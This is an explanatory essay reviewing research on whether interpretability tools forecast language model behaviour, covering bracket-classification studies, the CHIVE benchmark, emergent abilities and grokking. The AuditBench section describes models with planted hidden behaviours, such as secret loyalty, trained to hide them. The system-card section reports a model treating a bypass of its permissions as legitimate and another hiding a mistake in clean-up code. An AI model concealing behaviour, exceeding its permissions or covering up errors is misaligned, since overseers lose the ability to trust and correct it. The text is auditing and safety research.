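In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fit all the training data. The counting rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that no bracket closes before it has opened. Both rules accept `(())` and reject `()))`, but only the counting rule accepts `())(`, which has two brackets of each kind but closes one too early. Li and colleagues left strings like this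 out of the training data and used 1,000 of them as a test.

Every model got at least 99% of the familiar kinds of string right. On the unseen kind, some models accepted nearly everything, as the counting rule requires, and others rejected nearly everything, as the nesting rule requires. Eighteen of the one-layer models instead accepted any unseen string that began with an opening bracket. They can't have used this rule on familiar strings, because it would have misclassified half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early in training, and that the rest of the network overrides it only on familiar strings. If so, a component can have no noticeable effect on any input in a test set and still determine what the model does on other inputs.

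The models answer familiar strings almost identically, so those answers don't show which rule a model follows, but its attention heads might. Li and colleagues examined the heads at the end of the string, where the model produces its answer. They called a position a violation if more brackets have closed than opened by that point. In `())(`, only the third bracket is a violation. Counting brackets doesn't require locating violations, so Li and colleagues guessed that a model with heads that track violations on familiar strings has learned the nesting rule. A head counted as tracking violations if its attention separated them from other positions on at least 80% of the strings that contained both.

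The guess was mostly right. Of the two- and three-layer models with such a head, 96% rejected more than half of the unseen strings. But only 68% of the models that rejected more than half of them had such a head, so its absence was much weaker evidence of how a model would behave.

Li and colleagues then compared this forecast with one based on the training settings: the number of layers, the number of heads, and the strength of weight decay. They scored both by AUROC, which here is the probability that a forecast ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect forecast scores 1.

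| Information used for the forecast | Models with familiar training settings | Models with new training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a head tracks violations | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

With a record of how similar models behaved, someone who had never looked inside the models would therefore have made the better forecast. Without that record, the training settings were almost useless for prediction, but the attention heads still helped.

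The approach also worked on a second task, turning English statements into questions. "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" should become "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", but a model that always moves the first auxiliary verb will start with "Doesn't". Li and colleagues studied 79 models that had seen only sentences where moving the first auxiliary and moving the main verb's auxiliary give the same question. A head that attends to the main verb's auxiliary on those sentences predicted which models would move the correct one when the two rules give different questions, with an AUROC of 0.76. The models differed essentially only in their random seeds, so their training settings could not have predicted which rule each would use.

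### A head that predicts a rule and works against it

The two main types of head that track violations behave differently on the unseen strings. On `())(`, a "violation-detecting" head attends to the third bracket, where the error is. A "sign-matching" head attends to violations only if the string ends in one, as `()))` does. The unseen strings never end in a violation, because they have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. On `())(`, a sign-matching head therefore attends to every bracket except the third.

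Both types of head predict that a model follows the nesting rule. But when Li and colleagues replaced all of a model's attention patterns with uniform attention, models with violation-detecting heads became worse at rejecting the unseen strings, while models with sign-matching heads became better at it. Sign-matching heads therefore predict rule-following even though the attention patterns in those models hindered it on these strings. Li and colleagues think these heads may be a side effect of learning the nesting rule, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. In the English task, removing the predictive heads made almost no difference.

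Testing an ablation only on familiar inputs can also be misleading. Uniform attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by an average of only 0.6% but greatly changed the results on unseen strings, and the two effects correlated at only 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that backup components compensate for the damage on familiar strings but fail on others. Researchers usually measure a circuit's faithfulness on the kind of input they used to find it, so faithfulness could be high even if the circuit predicts little about unfamiliar inputs.

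These forecasts depended on unusually good conditions. Li and colleagues had designed the ambiguity themselves, so they knew which rules to look for, and they could check their guess on hundreds of models. Someone who studies a commercial chatbot has one model and no list of the rules it might have learned. If she thought of both rules, she could find out which one the model had learned by testing it on `())(`.

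### Whether an answer is correct

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), Huang, Tao and colleagues tried to predict whether a language model would answer a particular question correctly. They mostly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. One of their five tasks was to determine whether a price lies between two others, as in "Does the following item cost between $5 and $10? Item: $7."

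Earlier research had found that language models do this in two steps. One step checks that the price is above the lower limit, and the other checks that it is below the upper limit. The model answers "yes" only if both checks succeed. Huang and colleagues located each check by searching for a part of the activations that can be swapped between two prompts with the expected effect. They found the lower-limit check at the item's price in layers 8 to 10, and the upper-limit check in layers 11 and 12.

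Huang and colleagues use these locations in two ways. One, counterfactual simulation, tests whether the checks still work on a new prompt. For example, the prices may now be in pounds, and the model answers "yes" to an item that costs £7 when the limits are £5 and £10. If it used its normal procedure, both checks must have succeeded. To test the lower-limit check, the researchers take a question the model is known to answer correctly, such as whether $6 is between $8 and $12. The answer is "no" because $6 is below the lower limit. They then copy the result of the lower-limit check from the run with pounds into this run. If that result is "above the limit", the answer should switch to "yes". They repeat this with many known questions, and do the same for the upper-limit check. The more often the answer changes as expected, the more likely they judge the original answer to be correct.

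Value probing takes less computation. It trains a simple classifier to predict the result of a check from the activations, using only questions that the model answered correctly. If the classifier gives a 97% probability that the price in a new question is above the lower limit, the model has probably made the comparison correctly. If it gives 55%, the activations are close to the boundary between "above" and "below", so a mistake is more likely.

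Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to the words of its own answer, and with ordinary probes trained on right and wrong answers. They tested every method on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, first with dollar prices and then with a different currency symbol, which lowered the model's accuracy from 96% to 91%. The scores are again AUROCs:

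| Method | Dollars | New currency |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence in the first words of its answer | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Probe on activations unrelated to the two checks | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Probe on the last token of the prompt | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the activations that carry the two checks | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Value probing | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.91 | 0.86 |

The best ordinary probes beat both new methods when the currency was dollars, but they lost most of their predictive power with the other currency, while counterfactual simulation lost little. A probe may rely on any feature that happens to accompany correct answers in its training data. Counterfactual simulation uses the step that produces the answer, so it is less likely to depend on something that changes with the currency.

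Counterfactual simulation had the best score in eight of the ten settings with altered prompts, but it depends on reliably finding the answer in the model's output. When Huang and colleagues compared only the first words of the output, without picking out the "yes" or "no", the score with the new currency fell to 0.62, no better than confidence.

Counterfactual simulation also works best where researchers know the model's procedure. Huang and colleagues tried it on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. They knew something about how the model selects a letter, but not how it solves a problem in algebra or international law. On unaltered questions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.79, slightly below the 0.81 for confidence. Some activations in early layers had strong causal effects on the answer but hardly predicted whether it would be correct, probably because the model computes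 them equally well when it goes on to make a mistake.

Counterfactual simulation estimates whether a model's answer is right when no answer key is available. It doesn't save computation, since it needs that answer and many additional runs. For the price task, checking the answer with a calculator would be more accurate.

Li and colleagues' sign-matching heads predicted a rule without helping to carry it out. This is compatible with Huang and colleagues' results because the two studies used internals for different purposes. Li and colleagues used a head's behaviour on familiar strings as a sign of what a model had learned, so it didn't matter whether the head worked properly on unseen ones. Huang and colleagues already knew the procedure and wanted to know whether it had worked on a particular new prompt, which they could learn only from the parts that carry it out.

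### CHIVE: would this edit change the answer?

The largest test so far, *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), uses behaviour that nobody designed. It introduced CHIVE, an automated system that finds odd behaviour in language models and experiments on the prompts that produce it. In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a program containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma wrongly gave the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. The mistake appeared in only one of 30 responses after CHIVE renamed the parameters from `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, so the original names had apparently caused it.

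Karvonen and colleagues asked whether interpretability tools help predict the results of such experiments. They used counterfactual simulatability, a test that Yanda Chen and colleagues proposed in 2023. The test measures how well an explanation helps someone predict what a model does on altered inputs. For example, if "the parameter names misled Gemma" is a good explanation, it should help people predict that neutral names will prevent the mistake.

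To create the test, CHIVE sampled 30 responses to each of 4,714 prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 searched the responses for unexpected behaviour and ran about 10 to 15 experiments on each case. Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to write claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, they kept a claim as true only if the measured change was at least 50 points, and as false only if it was at most 15. The false claims were also plausible, because each described an edit that Opus had chosen to test. They then removed claims with a vague mechanism, an unreliable effect or several simultaneous changes, which left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

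The forecaster was another AI model, usually Claude Opus 4.8. It read the original conversation and estimated the probability that a claim was true. In some runs it could also make up to five requests to one of three tools:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The forecaster could ask it, for example, what Gemma took `max` to mean.
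- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of the activations at each token the forecaster selects.
- A sparse autoencoder lists the most active features at each selected token, with a short label for each.

The forecaster could not change the prompt or the activations, since that would have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with two other companies' models as forecasters. All the scores are AUROCs for claims about Gemma:

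| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved any of the forecasts, and two of them made Gemini's much worse. The tools didn't help with a second target model, Qwen3-8B, either. Allowing more requests or showing more tokens made no difference, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve each tool's prompts and settings. All four researchers had helped develop activation oracles, so they had little reason to hope for this result.

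### Why the tools didn't help

The forecaster did use the tools' output. In one case, a user had asked for a small model to build a chatbot with, and Gemma recommended MiniLM, which can't generate text. The claim was that Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt mentioned that the chatbot had to reply in natural language. The descriptions of Gemma's activations did not mention the difference between models that can generate text and models that can't. The forecaster concluded that the reminder would have no such distinction to act on, and lowered its probability for the claim, which turned out to be false, from 50% to 25%.

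In another case, someone asked about streamers' goals on Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma filled in "xqc". This is the name of a famous streamer, but it was also the default value for an unrelated tool in the same prompt. Without descriptions of Gemma's activations, the forecaster noticed that "xqc" appeared nowhere else in the prompt and gave a 56% probability that changing the default would matter. With the descriptions, which mentioned famous streamers, it decided that Gemma had chosen a celebrity and gave 32%. Changing the default completely stopped Gemma from filling in "xqc".

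Gains and losses like these roughly cancelled out. The natural-language autoencoder made the forecaster more likely to say that an edit would have no effect. The forecaster's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on claims where the edit had no effect and fell from 73% to 63% on claims where it did.

A more basic problem is that the tools describe what is in the activations, while forecasting the behaviour requires knowing what causes it. The outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt to be edited and the behaviour, but both were already visible in the conversation. Of 479 true claims, Karvonen and colleagues found only three for which the natural-language descriptions included a statement that one caused the other. Vaguer hints appeared for 47% of true claims, but also for 30% of false ones. Combining these hints with the forecast from the conversation alone raised the forecast's score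 by only 0.001.

The poor results may be partly due to the particular tools. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) reports that current oracles' answers are often vague and sometimes fabricated. Oracles are also hard to evaluate, because an oracle may reconstruct the conversation from the activations and base its answer on that, which adds nothing for someone who already has the conversation. The paper's improvements to training made oracles more convenient to use but only marginally more capable.

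All three tools also read activations. A circuit describes how components affect one another, so it could in principle supply the missing causal information, but CHIVE didn't test circuits. Karvonen and colleagues leave open whether this information is absent from the activations or present in a form that current tools can't extract.

Interventions can reveal such links. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) asked two models to judge whether the writer of a personal story was in the wrong. In some prompts, the user suggested that the writer was. The suggestion lowered the accuracy of one model, a DeepSeek model, from 72.3% to 62.5%, but Im and colleagues found explicit mentions of it in only 113 of 500 responses.

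To trace the influence, they held a response fixed and trained a small network to edit the activations halfway through the model, so that the model's next-token probabilities matched those it would have with the suggestion added or removed. Surprisingly, many of the most important edits were at the words of the question itself and at spaces, line breaks and punctuation, rather than at words that carry the argument. Activation patching in the original models confirmed that these positions carried a substantial part of the suggestion's influence. But the method requires running the model on both versions of the prompt, so it can explain how the suggestion affected the model only after someone has found that it did.

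Some researchers value interpretability tools mainly as a source of hypotheses to test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues checked four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a strange behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data had paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. The team gave two older Claude models a description of each behaviour without its cause and asked for five guesses. In each case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. But the people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have made guessing easier.

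Records of past behaviour, by contrast, did improve forecasts. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour, along with the measured results. On new claims, it scored within 0.03 of Opus 4.8, a far more capable model. A Llama model trained on the same claims predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well, so the improvement came from information about how Qwen behaves rather than from Qwen consulting its own internal state.

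### Finding planted behaviour

Interpretability tools have a better record in auditing games, like the one Amodei cited, in which people or AI agents look for a flaw that someone has planted in a model.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) turned the idea into a standard test with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country, and was further trained to make it less likely to disclose that behaviour. An investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, uses various tools to question the model, then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeds if any of them is right.

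The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The most successful tools didn't look inside the model. The best of them raised the success rate to 58.0% by having a second AI model write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text outside the usual chat format.

Tools that read or changed activations helped only with some models. Sheshadri and colleagues had planted each behaviour by training some models on 40,000 invented documents that described it and others on sample conversations that demonstrated it. For models trained on documents, and with the weaker of two methods of discouraging confessions, internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models trained on conversations, it stayed at about 34%. Activation oracles were among the best internal tools, while sparse autoencoders helped little with any type of model. One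 tool, which added a direction meant to make the model more honest, cut the success rate to 22.3%.

Karvonen and colleagues describe earlier auditing games, including AuditBench, as showing that such tools provide "clear uplift". This overstates the AuditBench result, where the gain was modest and depended on how the model had been trained. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the investigator, which sometimes didn't use the tool enough, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or failed to draw the right conclusion.

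Planted behaviour is still easier to find inside a model than the causes that CHIVE looks for, because narrow training often leaves traces in the activations that are unrelated to the current conversation. Suppose researchers train a model to keep the word "lighthouse" secret. If an activation oracle's output mentions lighthouses while the model is helping with a soup recipe, the investigator has a strong lead. Karvonen and colleagues report that this strategy worked on a model with a secret word. They looked at the point where the assistant's turn begins and flagged any concept that appeared nowhere in the conversation. The strategy wouldn't have helped with the `randomNum` mistake, because the parameter names were in the prompt and one would expect to find them in the activations.

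An auditor of a planted flaw may also have the model from before the flaw was added. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tests activation oracles and a simpler tool, the logit lens, which converts activations from the middle of a network directly into tokens. It applies each tool to the altered model's activations alone and to the difference between those and the original model's, which removes much of what the two models share. For Gemma's coding mistake, no earlier model is known to differ only in lacking the mistake.

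### What a forecaster knows without the tools

How much a model's internals improve a forecast depends heavily on what the forecaster could work out without them. For Li and colleagues' models with new training settings, a forecaster without internals would have almost no useful evidence, because the models' answers on familiar strings are nearly identical. In an auditing game, ordinary conversations may not reveal the hidden behaviour, though a good investigator can ask better questions. In CHIVE, the conversation contains both the cause and the behaviour, and Claude Opus 4.8 is already quite good at judging whether they are connected, so a tool has to provide information that a capable reader would miss.

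Huang and colleagues' baselines were much weaker in this sense. They included a model's confidence and a probe on its activations, which can't reason about the question, but not a capable model that reads the prompt and the answer. Opus 4.8 can presumably determine that £7 is between £5 and £10, so counterfactual simulation might add nothing to CHIVE's baseline on the price task. Its success would be more convincing on questions that are too hard for the reader model to answer but where researchers still know the tested model's procedure, if such questions exist.

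CHIVE's tools were used for a much harder task. Huang and colleagues knew in advance that the model makes two comparisons, and they used 10,000 pairs of prompts to find the activations that carry them. They could also swap those activations between runs. CHIVE's forecaster had five requests to find out what mattered in a conversation it had never seen, and the behaviour might involve anything from a programming error to the plot of a story. The forecaster could look at activations but not test what they did.

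The two studies do not show whether a method like Huang and colleagues' would work on open-ended behaviour. To apply it to the `randomNum` mistake, someone would first need a theory of how Gemma reads code, including a variable for the function's range, and then have to locate that variable. By then, they would probably have learned about the parameter names from the theory. The method could be worthwhile if the same variable also helped to predict mistakes in thousands of other programs.

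### Internal readings in system cards

AI developers already use these tools on behaviour that nobody planted. Anthropic reports some of the results in system cards, its published reports on the testing of new models. Karvonen and colleagues give two examples from recent cards: claims that a model considered it legitimate to get around its permissions, and that a model was aware that its clean-up code hid something it had done wrong.

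Both are claims about what a model represented when it acted, and neither covers what would have happened under other conditions. But, as Karvonen and colleagues point out, the first is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed its permissions had it considered the bypass illegitimate. That is a counterfactual prediction, the kind that the tools failed to improve in CHIVE. An experiment could test it, for example by stating in the prompt that the bypass is forbidden and running the model again. However, it is often difficult to design an edit that changes only the suspected cause. An explicit ban might also make the model suspect that it is being tested.

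CHIVE's results may not carry over to these cases. Most of its behaviours are simple, and a model that writes code to fool a grader may represent what it is doing more distinctly than a model that misreads a parameter name. Investigators also tend to report unusually specific or surprising tool outputs, which may be more informative than the average output in CHIVE. Some outputs matter even if they predict nothing about a particular edit. If a tool describes a model's activations in terms of concealment without being prompted to look for it, that is a good reason to investigate further.

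However, people can check CHIVE's behaviours by running an experiment, while developers often use the tools in system cards for questions whose answers nobody can check. There is little reason to trust a tool in those cases if it fails where its answers are easy to verify. Karvonen and colleagues, all of whom did this work at Anthropic or through its fellowship programme, conclude that causal claims based on such tools should count only as "suggestive evidence" for now.

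Anthropic's experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested is stronger evidence, because the researchers changed the model's activations instead of only reading them. When researchers only read activations, they could give a second investigator the same transcript without the internal readings and ask what the model seemed to be doing. Most case studies in system cards don't include this comparison, so we generally can't tell how much the internal readings added to what the transcript already showed.

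## Observations of training and scale: what appears only in the whole model

Machine-learning researchers often call a model's ability or tendency "emergent" when nobody had extrapolated it from smaller models or earlier stages of training.

### Abilities that smaller models lack

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models don't. Typically, performance stays close to guessing over a wide range of model sizes and then climbs well above it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), gives the example of three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. If the score had kept rising by seven points each time the model roughly doubled in size, the largest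 model would have scored only about 30%.

Experts have also misjudged what larger models could do. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the reason. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design but 540 billion parameters, later did better than guessing.

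Extrapolating from smaller models to larger ones tests whether one model's behaviour can be predicted from another's. The 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 isn't a part of the 175-billion-parameter one, so neither a successful nor a failed extrapolation shows whether the larger model's behaviour can be worked out from its own components. The size at which an ability appears can also vary with the model's design. One method of training models to follow instructions seemed to help only above roughly 68 billion parameters, but Wei and colleagues note that other researchers soon got it to work in smaller models of a different design.

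### Twenty steps in a row

Suppose a task has 20 steps, all of which must be right, and a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others. Its chance of completing the task is $p^{20}$.

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 82% |

If step accuracy rises steadily across four successive models, from 0.70 to 0.80, 0.90 and 0.99, their success rate on the whole task rises from almost zero to 82%. Someone who tests the first model on 100 questions will probably see no successes and conclude that it lacks the ability.

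The jump is a resultant of the smooth improvements, because anyone who knows the step accuracies can calculate it. The success rate is the product of the step accuracies, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum: $\ln(\text{success})=20\ln p$. However, the parts are steps of a task, not components of a network. Forecasting the fourth model's success also requires knowing its step accuracy of 0.99 in advance.

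Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, built this arithmetic into an objection to the whole idea of emergent abilities. They assumed that a model's average loss per token falls smoothly as its number of parameters $N$ grows, following $(N/c)^{\alpha}$ with $c$ positive and $\alpha$ negative. The probability of getting one token right is then $e^{-(N/c)^{\alpha}}$, and for an answer of $L$ tokens,

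$$\text{Accuracy}(N)\approx\left(e^{-(N/c)^{\alpha}}\right)^{L}$$

For long answers, accuracy stays near zero and then rises steeply, even though nothing sudden happens in the model. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the apparent jumps come from the choice of metric. They found that more than 92% of the cases people had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, used one of two all-or-nothing metrics. One counts an answer as correct only if it matches exactly, and the other only if the model gives the right option the highest probability.

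### Where the arithmetic holds and where it fails

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their account on four sizes of GPT-3, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. Performance improved smoothly with size when they scored each answer by how many tokens needed correcting instead of by whether the whole answer was right. Testing on many more questions showed that even the smallest models did better than chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts. If a model gets 90% of one-token answers right, it should get about 59% of five-token answers right.

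This supports the idea that a model's success rate on a long answer is roughly the product of its success rates on the individual tokens. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". His experiments are reasonable evidence for this view of the parts of an answer, but not of the parts of a network, which they didn't examine.

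Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the steps aren't really independent. One reason is that some questions are harder than others. Suppose step accuracy is 0.99 on half the questions and 0.81 on the other half. The average is 0.90, but the success rate on 20-step tasks is about 42% instead of 12%, because nearly all the successes come from the easy half. A model that checks its work also succeeds more often than the product of its step accuracies would suggest. If it catches and corrects half its errors, a step accuracy of 0.90 becomes 0.95 and its success rate triples to 36%.

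Steps can also get harder when they are part of a longer task. Berti and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues found that language models do long sums digit by digit and store partial results in their activations. The models had trouble with longer numbers, possibly because they lost some of these results. Suppose a model's accuracy per step is 99% in short problems but 95% in a chain of 20 steps. A forecast based on the short problems would give it an 82% chance of getting every step right, but the true chance would be 36%.

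One version of the rule doesn't require the steps to be independent. The chance of getting every step right is exactly the chance of getting the first right, times the chance of getting the second right given that the first was, and so on. But these are accuracies within the chain, and the obvious way to measure them is to run the model on the full task. Measuring each part alone isn't enough, as with Broad's water taps.

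Multiple-choice scores also depend on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a smaller model gives the right answer a probability of 0.30, more than any other option, and a larger model gives it 0.40. If the probability of one wrong answer rises from 0.20 to 0.45, the larger model will choose that answer instead. In later work summarised by Berti and colleagues, Schaeffer and others found that each step in converting a model's probabilities into a multiple-choice score weakens the relationship with scale. So even if the probability of the right answer rises smoothly with scale, it may not predict the score well.

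### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Wei and colleagues had already considered the objection about metrics. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models' loss improved with size even while their scores stayed close to chance. They argued that this improvement neither explains the jump in scores nor predicts the size at which it will happen. They also noted that some jumps occurred on classification tasks, where models don't produce a long answer that could be partly right.

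Berti and colleagues object to Schaeffer's alternative metric, which counts wrong tokens. The sum 4,237 + 5,487 is 9,724, and a model that answers 2,724 may have only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. A smooth fall in the number of wrong tokens may therefore not show that a model is learning to add. They also note that plotting accuracy on a logarithmic axis makes a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% look gentler than it is.

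Other researchers have found jumps with continuous metrics. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues followed models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters through training. Their performance on exam questions stayed flat until the loss on ordinary text fell below a threshold, then improved, whether measured by accuracy or by the probability of the right answer. The threshold was similar for models of different sizes, which suggests forecasting performance from loss instead of size. But models with similar loss can still perform differently. Berti and colleagues describe two versions of Llama 2 that Elhady and colleagues had trained further on other languages, one with some English mixed in and one without. The two predicted text in the new language almost equally well but differed by up to seven percentage points on multiple-choice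 tests.

Some jumps in performance follow from a model's design. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. This threshold is real, since no choice of metric removes it, but anyone who knows the minimum can predict that a shallower model will fail.

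Whether a model learns a task can also depend on chance. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained many models that differed only in their random seeds. At some sizes, the models split into one group that had learned a task and another that hadn't, and the split persisted under continuous metrics. Suppose the chance of learning the task is 20% at one size, 50% at the next and 80% at the largest. Someone who trains one model of each size may well see two failures followed by a success, which looks like a sudden breakthrough even though the chance rose steadily. Developers of the largest models usually have only one run of each size, so they can't measure this chance directly.

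Combining scores can also create or hide jumps. Berti and colleagues report that Wu and Lo (2024) sorted test questions by difficulty and found that, over a range of sizes, larger models did worse on hard questions and better on easy ones. The total score hardly changed until the trend on hard questions reversed, then rose quickly. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) cites a proposal by Michaud and colleagues that models learn separate skills in sudden steps, starting with those they need most often. A total over thousands of such skills would hide these steps and look smooth. The shape of the curve for a total score therefore gives little information about the curves for its parts.

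Researchers still disagree about how unpredictable abilities are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that nobody can yet tell whether new methods will make them easier to forecast, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) describes their suddenness as contested. The metric objection probably explains many of the original examples, particularly in arithmetic, but it doesn't explain the thresholds that Du and colleagues found or the split between random seeds.

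Some forecasts have worked without studying components. Berti and colleagues describe a method by Hu and colleagues (2023) that keeps sampling answers until one is right, so it can detect success rates far too low for an ordinary test. For the model in the table with a step accuracy of 0.70, 10,000 attempts would give about eight successes, while 100 would probably give none. Snell and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small models on a task and used the results to predict when larger models would manage it without fine-tuning, though only up to about four times the scale they had tested. An explanation in terms of circuits would have to improve on methods like these.

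### A network that adds on a circle

Jumps during training are easier to study, because researchers can save the network at every stage and examine each saved copy. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, which means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon got all of those right, but it did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

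Nanda and colleagues found that the network adds numbers by turning them into angles:

1. It represents each input $a$ by the sine and cosine of the angle $w_ka$, where $w_k=2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number called a frequency. It does the same for $b$.
2. The attention heads and neurons combine these into the sine and cosine of $w_k(a+b)$, using identities such as $\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y$.
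3. For every possible answer $c$, the output weights compute $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$.
4. The network adds up these values for several frequencies, and the answer with the highest total wins.

Subtracting 113 requires no extra step, because it corresponds to a whole number of turns around the circle, which leaves the angle unchanged. When $c$ is the right answer, the angle in step 3 is a whole number of turns and its cosine is 1, the maximum.

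The network relies on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Any one of them alone would barely separate some wrong answers from the right one. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 has a cosine of 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's 1. At the other four frequencies, its cosines are −0.99, 0.82, 0.99 and −0.42. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and this wrong answer about 1.4, though the frequencies' weights differ somewhat in the real network. The final score is a sum of waves that run through the whole network, and no single wave reliably gives the answer.

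The evidence for this description is strong. The five waves account for 95% of the variation in the network's logits. When Nanda and colleagues deleted all the other frequencies from the output, the loss fell by 70%, so those frequencies had only been adding noise. When they removed the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines of the five key frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27. Giving all 113 answers equal probability would produce a lower loss of $\ln 113$, or about 4.73.

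### Measures that move before the jump

Nanda and colleagues then used this description to study how the network had learned. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change more gradually than the behaviour they underlie. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the output, so it measures how well the trigonometric method works by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when only the key frequencies are removed, so it measures how well the network could do without that method.

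| Epochs (passes through the training data) | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Stays high | Stays high | Falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Stays high | Begins to fall | Rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Continues to fall | Levels off |

The network first memorises the training pairs, then spends thousands of epochs building the trigonometric method while the memorised answers still interfere on unseen pairs. In the last phase, weight decay, which penalises large weights, removes the memorised answers. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumps only then, so the method was present in the network well before it showed up in any ordinary test.

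These measures didn't forecast the jump, however. Nanda and colleagues calculated them using the five frequencies of the finished network, and someone watching at epoch 5,000 wouldn't have known which frequencies to keep. They also tracked how concentrated the weights were in a few frequencies, which doesn't require knowing the five, but this concentration rose sharply only in the last phase, along with the jump. Someone who knows that a method is forming still needs to know how complete it must be before behaviour changes. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when that will happen.

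The measures also do not carry over easily to other tasks. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that one frequency-based measure tracks progress on modular addition and another tracks progress on multiplication. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks trained on multiplication convert it into addition of exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, which is 5. The network looks simple when analysed in terms of these exponents. Such networks had seemed to use nearly all frequencies at once, which suggested a much messier method. Someone who monitored one with the tools for addition would have missed the structure.

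*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports predicting when an ability will appear in individual training runs of small transformers, with a lead of about 15% of training. The method records when a component known to form earlier appears, and multiplies that time by 1.19. If the component forms at step 10,000, the ability should appear at about step 11,900. Across four sets of tests, three of them blind, 39 of 40 predicted intervals contained the actual time. The full method raised no false alarms in 33 control runs in which the ability couldn't develop. Loss curves helped to rank the runs but, unlike the internal measurement, gave no advance warning.

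The method requires knowing the earlier component. Researchers know that component for induction heads, a type of attention head that also appears in the indirect-object circuit, but not for most of the abilities that worry them. Developers of the largest models also have only one training run, with no control runs to check for false alarms. The paper does not claim that the method would work for them.

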